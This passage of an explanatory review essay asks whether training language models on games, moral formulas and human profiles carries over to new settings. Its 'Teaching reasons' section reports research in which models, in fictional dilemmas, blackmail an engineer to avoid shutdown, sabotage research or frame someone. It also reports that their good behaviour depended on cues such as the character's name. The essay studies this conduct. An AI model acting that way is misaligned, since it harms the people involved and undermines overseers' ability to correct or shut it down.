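The selfish copy should choose the first strategy, and the moral copy should choose the second. The training answers included the calculation, so the models could learn the method as well as the result. In 80% of the examples, the intended formula gave a different answer from rival motives such as altruism or a dislike of inequality, which should have made it harder for the models to succeed with a vaguer rule.

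This selection seems to have created its own shortcut. The selfish copy cooperated every time it moved first in the six test versions. Given the beliefs it stated about the other player, defecting would have earned it more in all six. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too many cases in which cooperating first was the right answer.

The moral copy did better in this game. In one test version, mutual cooperation gave each player only 45, while two players who cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second would average 50. In that version, the formula recommends defecting after the other player cooperates, and the copy cooperated in that situation 32% of the time, compared with 100% in the other five versions. A model that had simply learned to cooperate would have kept cooperating.

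### Where the formula stops working

The trust and ultimatum games were not in the training data, but a selfish second player in either game needs to make only one comparison. In this trust game, a receiver ends up with 50 to 70 points after returning money and 80 or 90 after keeping it all, so a selfish receiver never returns anything. The selfish copy returned money 55% of the time. It did so 33% of the time when keeping everything was worth 80 points and 77% when it was worth 90, although the higher reward should have made it less likely to return money.

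In the ultimatum game, refusing an unequal split left the responder with 10 points, and accepting it paid between 15 and 40. Both formulas recommend accepting every time:

| | GPT-4o before training | Selfish copy | Moral copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted 40 points** | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| **Accepted 15 points** | 54% | 0% | 2% |
| **Accepted, all six versions** | 92% | 56% | 49% |

Training on either formula moved the model away from what that formula recommends. Hard arithmetic can't explain the failure, because comparing 15 with 10 is easier than the sums in the training examples. The trained copies had probably learned only how to fill in answers to one game.

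Lu and colleagues also asked the models about driverless cars, using questions from an earlier experiment with people. One question was how likely they would be to buy a car that sacrifices its passengers to save 20 pedestrians, with 100 as the highest score:

| Passengers | People | GPT-4o before training | Selfish copy | Moral copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The buyer and a family member** | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
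| **The buyer and a coworker** | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |

The researchers interpret the moral copy's steady answers as a sign that it treats everyone alike. But GPT-4o gave almost the same answers before training, so the steadiness is weak evidence that the training carried over. The selfish copy did change. Its answers averaged 20 but were split, since the published spread is what one would get from answers of 100 in a fifth of the runs and 0 in the rest. A selfish passenger should also prefer a car that protects its passengers, yet the selfish copy put its chance of buying one at zero in every run when a family member was aboard.

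The last test was furthest from the training. Two copies of a model ran competing firms for 300 rounds and set a price in each. If each firm maximises its own profit in a single round, both charge 1.47, and if they maximise their joint profit, they charge 1.93. One prompt stressed long-run profit and the other pointed out that undercutting a rival increases sales. The last column is calculated from the study's demand equation and shows what two firms following each formula would charge in a single round:

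| | Prompt about long-run profit | Prompt about undercutting | Price under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o before training** | 1.84 | 1.53 | |
| **Selfish copies** | 1.73 | 1.48 | 1.47 |
| **Moral copies** | 1.64 | 1.44 | 1.71 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that moral training may make firms' pricing programs less likely to collude. The moral copies did charge the least, but applying their formula would lead to higher prices. The formula calculates what a firm would earn if its rival charged the same price, and those earnings are highest at a price of 1.93. It leaves out customers, who would gain from low prices. The moral copies may have learned a general tendency to behave well, which could be useful, but their low prices can't be evidence that they applied the formula. Each average also comes from only three runs.

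### Better averages without better judgement

Training a model on other players' answers raises a similar problem, because its average can improve even if it still can't tell one game from another. A Princeton student found this in the senior thesis *Training Large Language Models on Human Strategic Behavior* (2026). The student had twelve models predict how often people chose each option in more than 2,400 two-player, two-option games, based on descriptions of the games. None predicted as well as an older formula from behavioural economics, which assumes that people think only a few steps ahead and make mistakes more often when they lose less by them.

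The student then fine-tuned four of the models on the human choices, and their predictions improved. When the models played the games themselves, which the training had not covered, their choices also moved closer both to people's and to the Nash equilibrium. However, the models had become less confident by about the same amount in every game and had not adapted to each game's payoffs, so the change may not be evidence of transfer.

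An invented example shows how this can improve a score:

| | People choosing A | Model before training | Model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First game** | 80% | 99% | 70% |
| **Second game** | 40% | 99% | 70% |

The model's average error falls from 39 percentage points to 20, even though it treats the two games identically both before and after. Comparing its choices in the two games would show this.

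An older experiment trained a small model on a larger model's answers. *Large Model Strategic Thinking, Small Model Efficiency* (Lore, Ilami and Heydari, 2024) used the four games and five stories that Lorè and Heydari had combined before. The 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 changed its choices with both the game and the story, while the 7-billion-parameter version mostly cooperated regardless of either. The researchers collected 300 answers from the large model for each of the 20 combinations, along with its stated motives, and fine-tuned the small model on them.

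They measured how much of the gap in cooperation the training closed. If the small model cooperated 90% of the time and the large one 50%, training the small model down to 70% would count as a 50% improvement. The average improvement was 46% on all games, 18% with new stories and 28% with new games. The new material included a story about sharing a room, the old dilemmas with different payoffs, and a public goods game.

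This measure has the same weakness as the thesis's scores. The small model cooperated too readily to begin with, so cooperating less everywhere would have brought it closer to the large model in many of the games. Its results with new stories count against that explanation, because it improved most in the prisoner's delight, where cooperating is best for everyone and the large model cooperated most. But it also got worse in some cases it had trained on. In the prisoner's dilemma about colleagues competing for a promotion, the small model already cooperated more than the large model before training, and it cooperated even more afterwards.

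The training examples combined answers with motives, so the results can't show whether the motives helped. Lore and colleagues doubted that the motives reflected how the large model really decided. A small model that copied the large one perfectly would also copy any shortcuts, including whatever made the large model so responsive to the story about friends.

### Telling a model whom to act like

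Instructions are cheaper than training, and they carried over between games fairly well in Abels and colleagues' experiment. In October 2026, Saponara, Abels and colleagues tested a more specific kind of instruction in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*. Social value orientation measures how much weight people give to others' outcomes relative to their own, based on how they divide money. The researchers gave eight models the scores of real people and had the models play the centipede game as those people might.

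In this game, two players take turns deciding whether to take most of a pot or pass. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn. Whoever takes gets 75% of it and the other player gets 25%. A player who takes on the first turn gets 30, but one who passes gets only 20 if the other player then takes. A selfish player who expects this should take immediately, even though waiting until the sixth turn would give the two players 240 in total. If nobody has taken by the end, both get nothing in one version and equal shares in the other.

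Without a score, most of the models made nearly the same choice every time, while people varied. GPT-5.1 always passed in the version with equal shares, and the newer GPT-5.4 always took from the third turn on. Adding the scores reduced the average error against human play by 25% in the version that ended with nothing and by 36% in the other. Even with the scores, a player who tossed a coin on every turn would have matched people better than six of the eight models did in the version that ended with nothing.

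The final turn is the most informative part of the experiment because it helps show whether the models considered what passing would do or merely associated generosity with passing. On earlier turns, the models took less often when given a more generous person's score, as people do, but either explanation could account for that. In the version that ends with nothing, passing on the last turn leaves both players with nothing, so a generous player should take. The models took more than 80% of the time there, and slightly more often with more generous scores. This is modest evidence that they considered the effects of passing, although a payoff of zero for both players is easy to notice.

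Matching human behaviour didn't require understanding the rules, however. GPT-5.4 Mini came closest to people in the version with equal shares, but it usually failed the comprehension questions taken from the human experiment. When Saponara and colleagues measured the models' own social value orientation, the results depended on the prompt and the order of the options. The models could apparently act out a preference without having a stable one.

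### Which description of a person helps?

In November 2026, Na, Zhu and colleagues tested many ways to describe a person besides a generosity score (*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*). One model read records of people playing earlier games and rated each person from 0 to 10 on features such as how sharply they cut their contributions after others behaved badly. Another model then played new games with one of these profiles in its prompt, including the behaviour that had justified the rating. The researchers compared its play with that of different people, under rules that had not appeared in the earlier records.

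They used public goods games, three-player bargaining over coloured chips, and a game in which players request an amount of money. In the standard form of the last game, players ask for a number from 11 to 20 and receive it, plus a bonus if they asked for exactly one less than the other player. A score of 0 means that the simulation did no better than an uninformed guess, and 100 means that it came about as close as a second group of people would:

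| | No profile | Best single feature | All features | Best general description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | −1.0 | 65.5 | 62.5 | 18.6 |
| **Bargaining** | 40.5 | 77.5 | 53.1 | 50.8 |
| **Money requests** | 12.2 | 73.5 | 70.8 | 37.1 |

The general descriptions came from existing collections of survey answers, backgrounds and invented personas. One well-chosen feature did better than any of them, and adding the rest did not clearly help. In public goods games, the best feature was the tendency to withdraw after others behaved badly.

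The profiles still worked when the rules changed within one kind of game, but they were much less reliable in a different kind. A profile based on money requests lowered the public goods score from −1.0 to −68.0, while profiles from the other two games improved the simulation of money requests. Na and colleagues suggest that a single request reveals too little about a person to be useful in other games.

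Even the success with money requests is partly due to averaging. The score of 73.5 comes from comparing all the requests made under similar bonus rules, so a model can score well if its overall mix of requests is right, even if it makes them in the wrong games. When the researchers compared requests made under exactly the same payoffs, the model did better with no profile than with either the best feature, sensitivity to payoffs, or all the features. Telling the model that people responded to payoffs apparently gave it a more human range of answers without helping it respond to the payoffs as people did.

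### Teaching reasons

The most encouraging evidence of transfer comes from training on reasons, in a setting with no payoff table. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wanted to stop models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where the model could act on its own. In one, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 did something seriously wrong 22% of the time.

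The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well. They then kept the same kind of dilemma but used answers that discussed the ethics of the situation. Finally, they tried something quite different, conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. The sizes are in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes:

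| Training examples | Size | Misbehaved in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **None added** | | 22% |
| **Good behaviour in similar dilemmas** | 30 million | 15% |
| **Good behaviour with ethical reasoning** | 30 million | about 3% |
| **More of the same, with reasoning** | 85 million | about 1% |
| **Advice to users** | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows make a fairly clean comparison. The model made the right choice in both sets of examples, so the improvement from 15% to 3% must come from how the answers explained or approached that choice. The results of the advice conversations also depended on the quality of the answers. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that revision, the rate was 19%, so merely talking about dilemmas achieved very little.

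The advice conversations also differed greatly from the test. Nobody was threatening to shut the model down, and it had no email account or other tools to misuse. The model could not have learned a cue such as "the engineer has a secret, so leave it alone" from these conversations. However, the researchers tried many sets of training data and used these same tests to see which worked, so the best-performing set may owe part of its success to chance.

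Separate audits are a better check, and Kutasov and colleagues ran an automated one covering a much wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best overall, while training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. The researchers warn that training on cases like those in the test can hide a problem without fixing it.

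Training on explanatory documents also transferred to new situations. The researchers trained models on text about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, none of which were about blackmail or the other tests. With a large enough set of documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning, which could have erased it.

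One of their experiments found a cue much like those in the earlier sections. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably better when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name, so its good behaviour depended partly on which character it was playing. Training on documents did not entirely solve this. Models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and the gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

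The absence of tools may have been another cue for good behaviour. Nearly all of Claude's earlier safety training consisted of ordinary conversation, and the good behaviour it produced did not carry over to tasks in which the model could act. The researchers added descriptions of tools to some of the training conversations, although the tools were of no use for the requests, and made the background instructions more varied. Misbehaviour in the tests then fell somewhat faster. If tools also appear in training, a model can't rely on their absence as a sign that it should behave well.

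These results don't establish that the trained models weigh considerations against each other. In all three kinds of test, the right answer was to refrain from something drastic, so a model that had become more cautious in general would pass them all. In one example, the trained model's reasoning compares five options before it accepts the shutdown, but stated reasons are weak evidence of how a model decides. A contrast set would help distinguish weighing from general caution. In one version, the model finds out about the engineer's affair, and in the other it finds out that he has been faking safety tests, which its instructions require it to report. A model that was only more cautious would keep quiet in both, while one that had learned the reasons would report the safety tests to the right person and still not mention the affair.

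Anthropic's own researchers remain doubtful about how widely such training applies. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement rather than an experimental result, but the researchers had spent much of the year investigating why Claude misbehaved, and they were writing seven months after the successes with advice and documents.
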